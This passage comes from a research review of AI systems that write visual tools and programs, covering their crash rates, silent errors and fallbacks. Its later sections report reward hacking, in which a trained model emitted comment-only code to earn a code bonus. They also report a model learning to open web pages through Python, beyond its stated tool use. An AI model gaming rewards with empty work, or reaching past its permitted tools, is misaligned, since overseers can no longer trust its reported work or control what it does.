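GPT-5's 68% is lower than Qwen3-VL-32B's 81%, but its admitted tools and duplicates add up to all 73 needs, so possibly none of its tools failed because of faulty code. Without the duplicates, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 of 50 cases, Qwen3-VL-32B in 67 of 77 (87%) and Qwen3-VL-8B in 24 of 66 (36%). This assumes that no tool appears in both columns, which Sun and colleagues do not state.

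The admission rate, however it is counted, is a poor guide to usefulness. The tools from Qwen3-VL-8B passed both checks, yet they lowered the agent's accuracy by three points, or about 54 of the 1,800 test questions, compared with using no new tools. They also lowered the scores of stronger agents based on Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-5, and all three agents did worse with them on a second benchmark, MMSearch. Tools from GPT-5 raised the score in all six combinations of agent and benchmark.

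Sun and colleagues offer this comparison as an illustration, not a statistical result. It comes out the same way in all six cases, but the cases are not independent because the agents shared each writer's tools.

GPT-5's tools produced average gains of 1.0 to 3.0 points across the main experiments, which covered three benchmarks related to the practice questions and ten unrelated ones. The small agent called at least one generated tool on 41% of the related questions and 16% of the unrelated ones.

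The successes often came from doing the steps in a better order. One question was when the man in a photo gave $50 million to create the Hastings Initiative. With only the base tools, the agent searched before identifying him and credited the gift to Eric Schmidt. A generated tool first identified him as Reed Hastings, and a single search then found the year.

The losses had several causes. A small number of tools returned incorrect information, and some questions failed because a tool confused one person or object with another. In other cases, the agent had the correct result from a base tool but replaced it with a wrong one from a generated tool. An agent could guard against this by checking further when two tools disagree.

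Sun and colleagues also read some of the code and found logic bugs in Qwen3-VL-8B's tools that had passed both checks and would have caused failures in use. In another example, a tool for identifying tall, slender buildings passed the static scan with three defects.

### When the description and the code disagree

Because agents choose tools by their descriptions, a tool can cause trouble even if its code works perfectly in some cases. Consider this version of the counting tool for the shelf:

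```python
def count_left_of(photo, thing, landmark):
    """Count objects of any kind to the left of any landmark."""
    landmark_box = find(photo, "kettle")[0]
    count = 0
    for box in find(photo, thing):
        if box.center_x < landmark_box.center_x:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The description is general, but the third line looks for a kettle whatever landmark the caller names. The tool answers the original question correctly. If someone later asks how many plates are to the left of the toaster, the tool counts the plates to the left of the kettle, or crashes if there is no kettle.

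GPT-5 and other models do make this kind of mistake. One candidate tool in ToolSmith had a name and description that covered wind speeds for hurricanes in general. But it was written for a practice question about one storm, Ernesto, and its code used that name and a misspelling of it as search terms. Sun and colleagues report that the tool failed on every other hurricane, though their shortened listing also accepts any title containing "hurricane" or "storm", so it may have worked on some. The model that reviewed the code caught the problem, and the tool never entered the catalogue. The trial run would have missed it because it tests only whether the code runs.

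A description can also leave out something important. GPT-5 wrote a tool that identifies a medical condition from a picture, partly by ranking websites by authority. It gave Wikipedia 100 points, the US National Institutes of Health 95 and the Mayo Clinic 90. Sun and colleagues present the tool as a success, and the ranking may well improve its answers. But placing Wikipedia above two medical institutions is questionable, and an agent cannot take the ranking into account unless the description mentions it.

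The mismatches described so far are accidental, but someone who can edit a tool description could also create one deliberately. That risk belongs with the attacks covered later.

### VADAR: descriptions before code

Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, take the steps in a different order. Their system, VADAR, answers questions about positions and sizes in three-dimensional scenes. It uses GPT-4o to write a set of function signatures before it writes any code. A signature gives a function's name and inputs, and here it comes with a short description. For the shelf, one might be:

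```python
def count_objects_left_of(image, object_name, landmark):
    """Return how many objects of this kind are left of the landmark."""
```

GPT-4o writes the signatures from a batch of 15 questions, without their answers. Separate calls to GPT-4o then write the code for one signature at a time. Each call includes all the other signatures, so `count_objects_left_of` can use a simpler function such as `is_left_of`. If that function has not been implemented yet, VADAR implements it first and then returns to the counting function.

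The Python interpreter tests each function on placeholder inputs. If Python reports an error, GPT-4o receives the message and revises the code, with a limit of five errors. GPT-4o then uses these functions to write a program for each question, again with up to five attempts.

Writing the description first gives the code a fixed specification to follow, whereas ToolSmith's generator produces the description and code together. The code may still not match the description, because the placeholder test detects only errors that stop the program. For example, a function that compares the wrong coordinates would pass.

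Tools that weren't written by models can have this problem too. Marsili and colleagues point out that VisProg's prepared function for finding things "behind" an object crops the picture to the area above that object. Things farther away often appear higher in a photo, but a lamp hanging over a table is above it without being behind it.

The stored functions seem to help. On 100 questions about CLEVR scenes, VADAR scored 66.7%, compared with 60.7% for a version that wrote each program from scratch. That version sometimes confused depth with left and right, a mistake that a well-tested `is_left_of` function would prevent.

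Marsili and colleagues also ran a test on CLEVR to separate coding errors from vision errors. They replaced the models that detect objects, identify their properties and estimate depth with the correct information about each scene, so any remaining errors had to come from the generated functions or the programs that called them.

| System | CLEVR with real vision models | CLEVR with perfect vision |
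|---|---|---|
| VADAR | 53.6% | 83.0% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 42.6% |
| VisProg | 31.2% | 39.9% |

With perfect vision, VADAR's accuracy rose by 29.4 points, so poor vision caused most of its mistakes. It still got 17% of answers wrong. ViperGPT and VisProg gained less because their programs were more often wrong.

VADAR reached 94.4% in a similar test on Omni3D-Bench, a set of questions about real photos. This figure deserves less weight because it covers only 50 questions, and the researchers checked the programs by hand because they lacked full measurements of the scenes. The 50 questions were also probably easier than average, since GPT-4o scored 53.7% on them and 42.9% on the whole benchmark.

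### Transductive Visual Programming: tools from solved problems

VADAR creates its functions before it has solved any problems that would show which ones are useful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transductive Visual Programming* that this is why many of the functions go unused. They found that 94.2% of VADAR's programs called at least one of the basic tools it started with, while the other 5.8% relied entirely on functions it had created. However, calling a basic tool is not in itself a failure, and a program can use both basic tools and created functions.

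The TVP system starts with five basic tools and solves problems before it creates new tools. For each question, it writes several candidate programs and runs them. A vision-language model then judges the results against the image, and TVP saves the best program if its score is high enough. When several saved programs solve similar problems, a language model turns their common steps into one function. For example, if many programs calculate the ratio of two objects' heights, the new function takes the two objects as inputs and returns the ratio.

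TVP tests this function on the problems it came from. It rewrites each saved program to use the new function and runs it again. If any program crashes, TVP rejects the function. If a new answer differs from the old one, the vision-language model checks against the image whether the new answer is at least as good. TVP also rejects the function if its share of acceptable answers is below a minimum.

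This test is much more demanding than ToolSmith's single run on a made-up input, because the function has to work on several real images. But TVP compares the new answers with its own earlier answers, not with known correct ones, so if all the saved programs made the same mistake, a function that repeated it would pass.

TVP also merges functions that do similar jobs and tests the merged version on all the problems that used the originals. It created 61 tools while working through Omni3D-Bench three times and kept 11. About 36% of its final programs relied entirely on tools it had created.

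On the 501 questions, TVP scored 33.3%, compared with 29.9% for VADAR and 27.2% for GPT-4o answering directly. These scores are lower than those Marsili and colleagues report for the same benchmark because Wu and colleagues counted a measurement as correct only if it was within 10% of the true value. The new tools account for less than half of TVP's lead over VADAR. A version of TVP that saved solved examples but created no tools scored 31.7%, so the tools added 1.6 points, or about eight questions.

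The tools helped more on hard questions, but not at first. In the first pass, the full system scored 4.5 points lower on these questions than the version without new tools, but by the third pass it scored 6.7 points higher. On 256 questions from other benchmarks, TVP scored 52.3% using its existing tools, while VADAR scored 32.8% even though it wrote new functions for those questions.

### Evidence from outside vision

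Researchers have tested generated tools more thoroughly on tasks that do not involve images. Their results do not establish how often visual tools fail, but they show how many problems can go undetected in a successful trial run.

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, gave models a plain-language requirement and asked them to build a complete set of tools. They describe the task in two steps:

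*P*(*s*, *e* | *x*) = *P*(*s* | *x*) · *P*(*e* | *s*)

Here *x* is the requirement, *s* is the interface (the tools' names, inputs and descriptions) and *e* is the working code. The formula gives the probability that a model produces a particular interface and code. The last term does not contain *x*, so the model writes the code from the interface, not the original requirement. If the interface leaves out a necessary input, the code will probably lack it too.

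The benchmark has 86 sets of tools, 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests, which are small tests that compare a function's output with the expected result. Each model tried the job both in a single attempt and with a repair loop, in which it could run its code and fix problems for up to ten steps. A fixed agent then tried to complete tasks with the finished tools. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.1, one attempt | GPT-5.1, with repair | Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | Gemini 3 Flash, with repair |
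|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools start and respond | 0.759 | 0.941 | 0.140 | 0.977 |
| The interface matches the reference | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary unit tests | 0.281 | 0.421 | 0.084 | 0.448 |
| Strict unit tests, with unusual and invalid inputs | 0.161 | 0.246 | 0.037 | 0.255 |
| Tasks completed by the agent | 0.372 | 0.604 | 0.103 | 0.581 |

Repair nearly eliminated failures to start, but scores on the strict tests stayed around 0.25. This makes sense because a model can use an error message to find what to fix, but has no such signal when the code runs and returns a wrong result. The agent could still complete many tasks, probably because ordinary tasks rarely include the unusual inputs used in the strict tests. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

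Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked more closely at this gap between completing a task and having a working tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, created 222 tools for jobs such as decoding unfamiliar file formats and fitting curves. The researchers then tested each tool on 10 to 22 inputs that the model had not seen, and 215 of the 222 tools gave no correct answers. Hand-written tools passed all of the tests, so the tests were solvable.

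During the same sessions, the agents completed about a third of their tasks. A tool that works on the current task can still be useless for the next one. In a separate run with the larger Claude Sonnet, one session scored 95% on its tasks even though its decoding tool failed on every unseen input.

The figure of 215 out of 222 comes from only one small model and simplified versions of published tool-creation methods. Some of the zero scores may also be unfair. In the Sonnet run, a function that calculates a standard checksum, a number used to detect damaged data, scored zero for correctness. Even a perfect checksum function would fail if the tests required it to decode a whole file. Not all of the failures were silent, since the tools crashed on about half of the deliberately difficult inputs.

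*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler failure. Tam, Lin and colleagues ran KTCE, a tool-creation system by other researchers, with a small language model on 24 types of task. For about half of them, KTCE produced a tool that ran without errors but only returned an empty string.

The effect on accuracy depended on whether the model needed the tool. The model scored 96.2% on finding greatest common divisors, which it could do by reasoning in words, and 0% on converting numbers between bases. Some of the language model's responses were also lost during the runs, so the results may reflect a poor set-up as well as weaknesses in KTCE.

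Tam and colleagues found mismatches between descriptions and code in their system, SMITH, which trains one model both to write tools and to use them. In an early training run, the share of new tools whose description named a function missing from the code rose from zero to 13.5% in one training step. An agent that tried to call such a tool would find nothing to run. Software can easily detect this fault, unlike a misleading description, because it only has to compare two names.

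SMITH also describes a stronger check, this time on images. Tam and colleagues had the trained model write a tool for GQA, the set of photo questions used to test VisProg and ViperGPT. They gave it ten sample questions with answers but no photos, and let it use three prepared functions for locating objects, cropping, and answering simple questions about a picture. The model wrote ten versions of the tool, and the researchers ran each on 100 questions with known answers. They kept the best version, which answered 42.6% of the 2,516 test questions correctly.

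## How often generated programs crash or give wrong answers

SMITH's tool got 57.4% of its GQA questions wrong, but the score alone does not show why. A system could miss the correct answer to the shelf question, 3, for three different reasons:

- **Execution failure.** The program crashes because `find` returns no kettle.
- **Wrong program logic.** The program compares positions with `>` instead of `<`, so it counts the mugs on the right and prints `1`.
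- **Vision model error.** The program is correct, but `find` mistakes the red bowl for a mug.

These causes can overlap. In the first example, a vision model's mistake leads to the crash. A study that counts crashes would record an execution failure, while a study that looks for the original cause would attribute the failure to `find`. Published failure rates depend on how a study classifies failures and on what the system does after a crash.

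### How a fallback model hides crashes

Many systems pass a question to a fallback model when the program fails. The overall accuracy is then:

overall accuracy = P(runs) × accuracy when it runs + P(fails) × fallback accuracy

P(runs) is the share of programs that run to the end, and P(fails) is the share that do not. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions. In both, the programs are right 50% of the time when they run, and the fallback model is right 45% of the time. The first system's programs crash on 50 questions, and the second system's crash on 400.

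- First system: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 45% = 49.75%
- Second system: 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 45% = 48.00%

The second system crashes eight times as often as the first, but its accuracy is less than two points lower, so a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would not suspect a problem.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PropTest*, report enough figures to repeat the calculation for a real system. They ran ViperGPT on GQA with Llama3-8B, a small open language model, as the program writer and BLIP-2 as the fallback model. 3.3% of the programs failed. Without the fallback model, the system scored 39.1%. If every failure counted as a wrong answer, the programs that ran were right about 40.4% of the time. BLIP-2 scored 42.4% when it answered all the questions by itself. If it did equally well on the failed questions, the overall accuracy would be:

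0.967 × 40.4% + 0.033 × 42.4% = 40.5%

The actual score was 40.1%, which suggests that BLIP-2 correctly answered only about 30% of the questions on which the programs failed. This estimate is rough because of rounding, but those questions were probably harder than average for BLIP-2 too.

BLIP-2 also did better alone than the whole system did. If every program had crashed, the score would have risen to 42.4%.

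The 3.3% figure also excludes programs that pass the whole question to BLIP-2 through a branch in their own code, because these programs run without an error.

Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, found similar additions for handling failed programs in ViperGPT's published code. The code queries BLIP-2 if a program fails on GQA, and returns an "average" box if a program fails to return a box around an object. They argue that such additions improve the results but make it hard to tell how well the programs themselves work. The best version of their own system scored 33.4% on GQA, while PaLI-3, the vision-language model that its programs call, scored 40.1% on its own.

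### Crash rates in the 2024 studies

Koo and colleagues counted crashes from syntax errors, which prevent Python from parsing a program, and runtime errors, which stop a program partway through. With Llama3-8B, ViperGPT's failure rate ranged from 1.0% on A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, to 7.6% on RefCOCO+, where the system must find an object from a description that does not mention its location. Most failures were runtime errors, including 322 of the 411 on GQA.

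Stanic and colleagues found a higher rate on RefCOCO, where the task is also to find a described object but the description can include location words. With ViperGPT's functions and Google's code-bison model, 12.8% of questions ended in an execution failure, compared with 5.0% in Koo and colleagues' test. Part of the gap may be because Stanic and colleagues also counted as failures results of the wrong type, such as text instead of a box, and cases where the object detector found nothing usable.

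Two changes reduced the failure rate to 4.8%. The first gave the code model better examples by trying 16 questions with known answers and adding the programs that worked to later prompts. The second lowered the object detector's confidence threshold for reporting an object whenever the detector failed, then ran the program again. The same changes reduced the failure rate from 9.1% to 3.8% when the programs could also call more specialised functions, such as one that returns the object to the left of another.

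The share of accurate boxes also rose, so the changes did more than replace crashes with wrong answers. But lowering the detector's threshold still risks this. It might help the detector find a dim kettle on the shelf, or it might make the detector mistake a teapot for a kettle.

Stanic and colleagues also tried two ways of retrying after a crash. Showing the model its failed code and the error message brought no improvement after the first attempt. Asking for a new program from scratch helped, and more attempts helped more. They suggest that a model poor at correcting itself tends to repeat the code it was just shown.

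Across the three studies, ViperGPT's failure rate ranges from 1% to 51%, depending on the task, the code model and the definition of failure. The highest rate comes from the test by Kamali and Kordjamshidi described earlier, where only 49% of ViperGPT's programs ran on a set of difficult object descriptions, even though GPT-4o wrote the programs.

### Faulty programs or faulty vision

Error logs don't show whether a wrong answer came from faulty program logic or a vision model's mistake, so researchers have to read the programs and look at the intermediate results. Gupta and Kembhavi did this for about 100 samples from each of VisProg's tasks. On GQA, incorrect programs were the leading cause of error, affecting 16% of the samples. On NLVRv2, where the system judges whether a statement about two photos is true, the bigger problem was the model that answered questions about each photo. They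 estimated that a better model for this step could improve performance by up to 24%.

In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attributed a larger share of ViperGPT's errors to faulty programs. They examined 100 examples from each of three benchmarks (GQA, NLVRv2 and RefCOCOg, which uses longer object descriptions) and attributed 58% of the errors to program logic, with a range of 49% to 62% across the benchmarks. In one example, the question is whether the skiers' jackets are the same colour. The program correctly collects two different colours, but its last line returns "yes".

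They also checked programs that had produced the right answer, 100 from each benchmark, and found faulty logic in 13% on TallyQA (a counting benchmark), 16% on GQA, 19% on RefCOCO and 40% on NLVRv2. NLVRv2 has only two possible answers, so a faulty program often gets the right one by luck. A system's accuracy can therefore overstate how many of its programs would work on another image.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, reached a very different conclusion about VisProg when DeepSeek-V3, a much newer language model than GPT-3, wrote the programs. They inspected 100 examples from each of GQA, NLVRv2 and Open Images, a set of questions about photos, and found "very few incorrect program errors". Most errors came from the vision models.

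In one example from Wan and colleagues, a program has to identify what a large door is made of. The vision model gives "glass" a probability of 0.318 and "wood" 0.317, so the program returns "glass", although the door is wooden. After the researchers trained the vision model on questions with known answers, the probability of "wood" rose to 0.722 and the same program gave the right answer. This training raised VisProg's accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVRv2. It changed only the vision models, so the gains support the researchers' view that vision errors were common.

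### Why the studies disagree

| Study | System | Program writer | Sample | Role of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022 | VisProg | GPT-3 | About 100 per task | 16% of GQA samples |
| Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024 | ViperGPT | CodeLlama in the main tests | 100 from each of three benchmarks | 58% of errors |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | VisProg | DeepSeek-V3 | 100 from each of three benchmarks | "Very few" |

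The nearly fourfold gap between 16% and 58% overstates the difference in how often programs were wrong, because the first figure is a share of all samples and the second is a share of errors. VisProg got about half of its GQA questions wrong, so 16% of samples is roughly a third of its errors. ViperGPT with the smallest CodeLlama model got about 57% of GQA questions wrong. If 49% to 62% of those errors came from the program, wrong programs affected about 28% to 35% of all questions, which is about twice VisProg's rate.

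The choice of system may explain some of the remaining gap, because VisProg's restricted language allows fewer kinds of logic error than the Python that ViperGPT uses. But ViperGPT's programs were often simple too. Of those that Wu, Lin and colleagues checked, 68% contained no loops.

VisProg's results most likely changed between 2022 and 2025 because of the model that wrote the programs, since DeepSeek-V3 had several more years of progress behind it than GPT-3. The system was the same in both studies, and both used GQA, so the task is not an obvious explanation. However, a larger code model does not always help much. In Wu, Lin and colleagues' tests, replacing the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama with a 70-billion-parameter version raised ViperGPT's accuracy from 43.1% to 46.1% on GQA and from 59.7% to 68.1% on NLVRv2, but lowered its score on RefCOCO from 56.2% to 54.0%.

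The 2025 finding of "very few" wrong programs on everyday photos does not imply the same for harder spatial questions. In the perfect-vision test described in the previous section, VisProg still got about 60% of its answers wrong on CLEVR scenes.

Labelling is harder to assess. If a program passes a complicated question whole to a vision model and the model answers wrongly, one inspector might blame the model and another might blame the program for not breaking the question up. Studies that examine only wrong answers also miss faulty programs that gave the right answer by luck, and the NLVRv2 results suggest that there can be many. Having the same people label programs from several code models, without knowing which model wrote which, would reduce the uncertainty about labelling more than another separate sample of 100.

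Even a correct program may give less accurate answers than asking a vision model directly. Wan and colleagues found that the vision-language model InternVL1.5 scored 63.2% on GQA when it answered directly and 56.3% when VisProg's programs called it. This is probably because errors add up over several steps. If a program needs two answers from a vision model and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, both are right only 64% of the time. Cropping can also remove context that the model needs.

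### PropTest: checking what kind of answer comes back

PropTest, by Koo and colleagues, borrows the common software practice of writing tests before the program. Given a question, a language model first writes up to four checks on the answer. For "What appliance is above the bananas?", the checks require the answer to be one or two words of text that name a type of appliance. The model then writes the program with the checks as input. If the program crashes or its answer fails a check, the question goes to the fallback model.

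The total number of errors rises by design because a failed check counts as an error. The table shows the results when Llama3-8B writes the programs.

| Benchmark | Crashes, ViperGPT | Crashes, PropTest | Failed checks, PropTest | All errors, PropTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 411 (3.3%) | 263 (2.1%) | 1,001 | 1,264 (10.0%) |
| A-OKVQA | 11 (1.0%) | 5 (0.4%) | 169 | 174 (15.2%) |
| RefCOCO | 281 (5.0%) | 254 (4.5%) | 617 | 871 (15.4%) |
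| RefCOCO+ | 435 (7.6%) | 257 (4.5%) | 875 | 1,132 (19.8%) |

Crashes fell on all four benchmarks, and accuracy on GQA rose from 40.1% to 46.1%. Many of the failed checks caught silent failures that ViperGPT would have returned as answers.

Most of that gain came from writing the checks rather than running them. When Koo and colleagues showed the checks to the code model but did not run them on the answers, accuracy was already 45.8%. The checks seem to help mainly by giving the model a description of a sensible answer before it writes the program. However, PropTest did not improve on ViperGPT on A-OKVQA with the fallback model turned off; both scored 42.8%.

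The checks test whether an answer is plausible, which is much easier than testing whether it is true. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", a "yes" still passes. Koo and colleagues found many wrong answers that passed for this reason. In the shelf example, a check that requires a whole number would accept both 3 and 4.

Some checks also reject correct answers. Of GQA's official answers, 8.3% failed the more elaborate checks and 4.3% failed a simpler set. For tasks that involve finding an object, the checks query the same kinds of vision models that the program uses, so if a model misidentifies a bowl as a mug, the check may accept the error.

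### VDebugger: finding and rewriting the faulty part

VDebugger runs a generated program one line at a time and records each line, the changes in the variables and any error message. A trained model called the critic uses this record to estimate how likely the program is to be correct. If the estimate is too low, the critic marks the part that seems wrong, and a second model, the refiner, rewrites only that part. The process can repeat up to three times.

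Training these models required pairs of correct and faulty programs. Wu, Lin and colleagues started with programs that had given the right answer, removed a random part and had a language model fill the gap. The model usually restored working code, so they blocked its top prediction at points where its confidence was lower. On TallyQA, this raised the share of programs that became faulty from 3.7% to 38.9%. They collected 47,700 pairs. Some of the programs labelled correct had reached the right answer by luck, so the training data contained errors.

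The critic correctly classified programs as right or wrong in 67% to 81% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the refiner repaired only 10% to 57% of the incorrect programs. The refiner's lowest rate was on TallyQA, which suggests that it would also have difficulty with the shelf question, since both involve counting. The detailed record of the run raised the critic's accuracy by 7.7 points on average, but the refiner's success rate by only 1.0 point.

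With the smallest CodeLlama model, VDebugger raised ViperGPT's average score over six benchmarks from 51.7% to 53.6%. Two existing methods that asked the language model to debug its own code without special training lowered the average to 51.4% and 48.7%. VDebugger also raised the average score of programs written by GPT-3.5 by 2.2 points. VDebugger increased the time per question by 56%, mostly because the system had to rerun programs.

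The critic and refiner read only text, not the image. They could detect that a program found two jacket colours and still answered "yes". They would have more trouble detecting the red bowl error, because a record that lists four mugs and prints `4` looks consistent. VDebugger still sometimes recovered from a vision model's mistake by querying the image in a different way.

### Thyme: correcting small mistakes before the code runs

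Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to write code that crops, rotates and otherwise edits images. Models of this size often make minor mistakes, such as wrong indentation, a missing import or a crop that extends past the edge of the photo. Thyme corrects many of these automatically:

- It fixes the formatting and indentation.
- It loads common libraries and defines the image's location in advance.
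- It keeps variables and imports from earlier turns, in case later code depends on them.
- It looks for variables whose names contain "box" or "coord", assumes that they hold crop coordinates and adjusts them to fit inside the image.

During training, Thyme also varies the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Zhang and colleagues use 1.0 for ordinary reasoning, to encourage variety, and 0 for code, where one stray character can make the program fail. They report that at higher temperatures most of the code written in training was invalid, and that the model gradually learned to avoid writing code. The lower temperature makes the code more reliable, but it cannot correct a plan that was wrong before the model started writing code.

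Most of these corrections are unlikely to change what the program does, but adjusting crop coordinates can turn a crash into a silent failure. Suppose the shelf photo is 1,000 pixels wide and the program should enlarge a mug between 400 and 620 pixels from the left edge. The model mistakenly writes the code for a photo 2,000 pixels wide, so it doubles the coordinates to 800 and 1,240. A strict cropping function would reject them, and the model would receive an error message. An automatic adjustment could instead change the range to 800 to 1,000, and the code would run and return a clear picture of the wrong mug.

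Zhang and colleagues say that the corrections do not change the purpose of the code. That is reasonable when a crop extends a few pixels past the edge, but not when the coordinates are completely wrong. Their published comparisons test training methods and rewards but not this adjustment, so they do not show how often it hides a serious mistake. A system could reduce the risk by telling the model whenever it changes a crop and by refusing to make large changes.

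A bad crop can lead to a wrong answer because models do not always detect it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained only on single-turn examples would answer from the wrong part of the image without trying another crop. They added training examples in which the model corrects a bad crop on the second turn.

They also published three cases in which the finished system went wrong, none of which involved a crash:

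- **No code when it was needed.** Asked which machine had the highest occupancy rate in a detailed chart, Thyme did not enlarge the chart. It listed excavators at 78.8% and telehandlers at 72.2%, then chose telehandlers.
- **Code that did not help.** Thyme wrote a program to multiply 0.5 by 9 in a geometry problem. The multiplication was correct, but Thyme had confused two sides of the triangle, so it gave the length of the wrong one.
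- **The wrong crop.** To read a train's number, Thyme cropped an irrelevant part of the photo. It then stated that the crop confirmed the number 2001, which was the right answer.

All three would pass a test that checks only whether code runs, and the train question would also pass one that checks only final answers.

### Whether access to code helps overall

Thyme scored higher than the model it started from in most tests. On V\*, the visual search benchmark, the score rose from 76.4% to 82.2%, but on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, it fell from 88.4% to 86.3%. These differences reflect both running code and extra training.

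In *VLM-in-Sandbox*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of code access by giving it to existing models without training them. They tested four models on 6,350 examples from seven benchmarks. Each model first answered directly, then worked in a plain sandbox, where it could run code and every image it produced stayed in the conversation. In the full method, the model could produce any number of images but chose up to two to keep in view.

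| Model | Direct answer | Plain sandbox | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.81% | 64.95% | 67.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.11% | 78.41% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.99% | 76.79% | 78.08% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.50% | 56.79% | 58.11% |

Code access helped three of the four models even in the plain sandbox, but the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, lost 0.86 points, or about 55 correct answers. The loss came mainly from MMStar, a benchmark of general visual reasoning, where the model got about 59 fewer answers right. The full method reversed the overall loss, which suggests that too many intermediate images had contributed to it. All four models are small or older, so the gains may be different for the strongest current ones.

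The benefit of code also depends on the type of question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a set of mathematical problems rose from 39.14% to 61.18% in the plain sandbox, because code is good at exact calculation. Qwen3.5-9B did worse with code on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, averaging 71.55% over three runs with the full method and 75.03% when it answered directly.

An average gain can hide many new mistakes. With the full method, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 734 answers it had got wrong without code, but it also got 411 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Yang and colleagues suggest using the sandbox only for questions that need it. The system would have to choose those questions without knowing the correct answers, and poor choices would lose some of the 734 corrections.

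Crashes explain few of the wrong answers in this study. In a separate run of Qwen3.5-9B in the plain sandbox, only 10 of 1,260 examples involved a failed tool call. In the main test, the same model got about 389 of those 1,260 questions wrong. The count may leave out Python errors that the model read and fixed, but errors it fixed successfully would not explain wrong answers.

A model can also reach a correct answer by misreading the evidence. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "yes" to a question about a parking aisle. Its code had drawn boxes around the backs of parked vehicles, and the model mistook them for arrows painted on the road.

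## Code that runs but is empty, ignored or unexpected

A program can run without error and still contribute nothing to the correct answer that follows. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) describes a system that had to name the material of a glove in a photo of street food. It wrote Python that loaded the original photo and displayed it again, without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered correctly. A model with no tools also answered correctly on its first try.

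One experiment tested how often tools matter by running Thyme and DeepEyesV2, another system that writes image code, first with tools and then with a prompt that forbade code. The table covers only the questions on which each system called a tool.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
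| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Tools spoiled about as many answers as they corrected, but they helped DeepEyesV2 on some benchmarks. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, it scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without. It still scored 87.1% when Guo, Yu and colleagues kept its code but blanked out the result. Writing the code may help the model organise its reasoning, or the ban on code may have lowered the 83.3% because the model had not met such a ban in training. The result of the code seems to matter more on MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems, where blanking it out lowered the score from 52.2% to 48.0%.

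### What the reward encourages

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and software gives each attempt a score called a reward. Training then adjusts the model so that it produces more attempts like the high-scoring ones.

If training rewards only the final answer, a model earns no more for writing a program that counts the red mugs on the shelf than for a lucky guess of 3. Such a reward can even discourage the model from writing code, because a bug can make the answer wrong. A bonus for writing code removes that pressure, but the model may then collect the bonus with code that does nothing. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

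In pilot experiments, *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, without a bonus for writing code. The model occasionally tried to write Python, but the code was often buggy or would not run. As training continued, it gradually stopped writing code and gave only a short chain of reasoning and an answer.

The researchers then added a code bonus taken from an earlier system, DeepEyes. At first the model wrote correct, working programs. Later it settled on exactly one block of code per question, which typically held only placeholder comments. Comments are notes for human readers, and Python skips them. For the shelf question, such a block might be:

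```python
# Find the kettle
# Count the red mugs to the left of it
```

Python accepts this without an error and does nothing. A system that counted successful runs would count this one.

*CodeDance* also warns that rewarding every successful tool call leads to needless calls and reward hacking on easy problems. In its tests, adding the DeepEyes bonus raised the V\* score from 84.8% to 86.4% but lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 66.8% to 65.6%. A likely reason, given in *FaithEyes* (2026), is that helpful and unhelpful calls get the same credit.

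### Worked examples before reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues concluded that the model first needed supervised training to imitate worked examples. They chose questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in at most two of eight attempts. Stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote solutions with code, and the researchers kept only solutions with a correct answer and no code errors. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer and the required format but no bonus for using code.

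On V\*, the original model scored 63.9% with tools and 78.5% without them. Supervised training raised the score with tools to 78.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.8%. The final model called tools on fewer questions than it had after supervised training, but the number of calls still varied widely, so it had not returned to one code block per question.

The remedy added worked examples to the final training and removed the bonus, so the pilots do not show that worked examples alone would have prevented the empty comments.

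Worked examples also don't always keep a model writing code. When *CodeDance* followed supervised training with rewards for only the answer and format, the average number of turns on V\* fell from 2.01 to 1.00, which suggests that the model had stopped using code there. Its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.8%. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a model rewarded only for accuracy eventually moved towards reasoning only in words. DeepEyesV2 may have kept using code because its developers reserved questions that the original model could solve with tools for the reinforcement learning stage.

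### Web pages fetched through code

In one published run, Python code written by DeepEyesV2 opened web pages. Hong and colleagues report that the supervised training data included no such behaviour and that the model learned it during reinforcement learning. They do not say how often it happened.

The system already had a search tool, which returned page titles and short excerpts. The system's published instructions described Python as a way to analyse images and prohibited writing files to disk, but did not mention network connections from Python.

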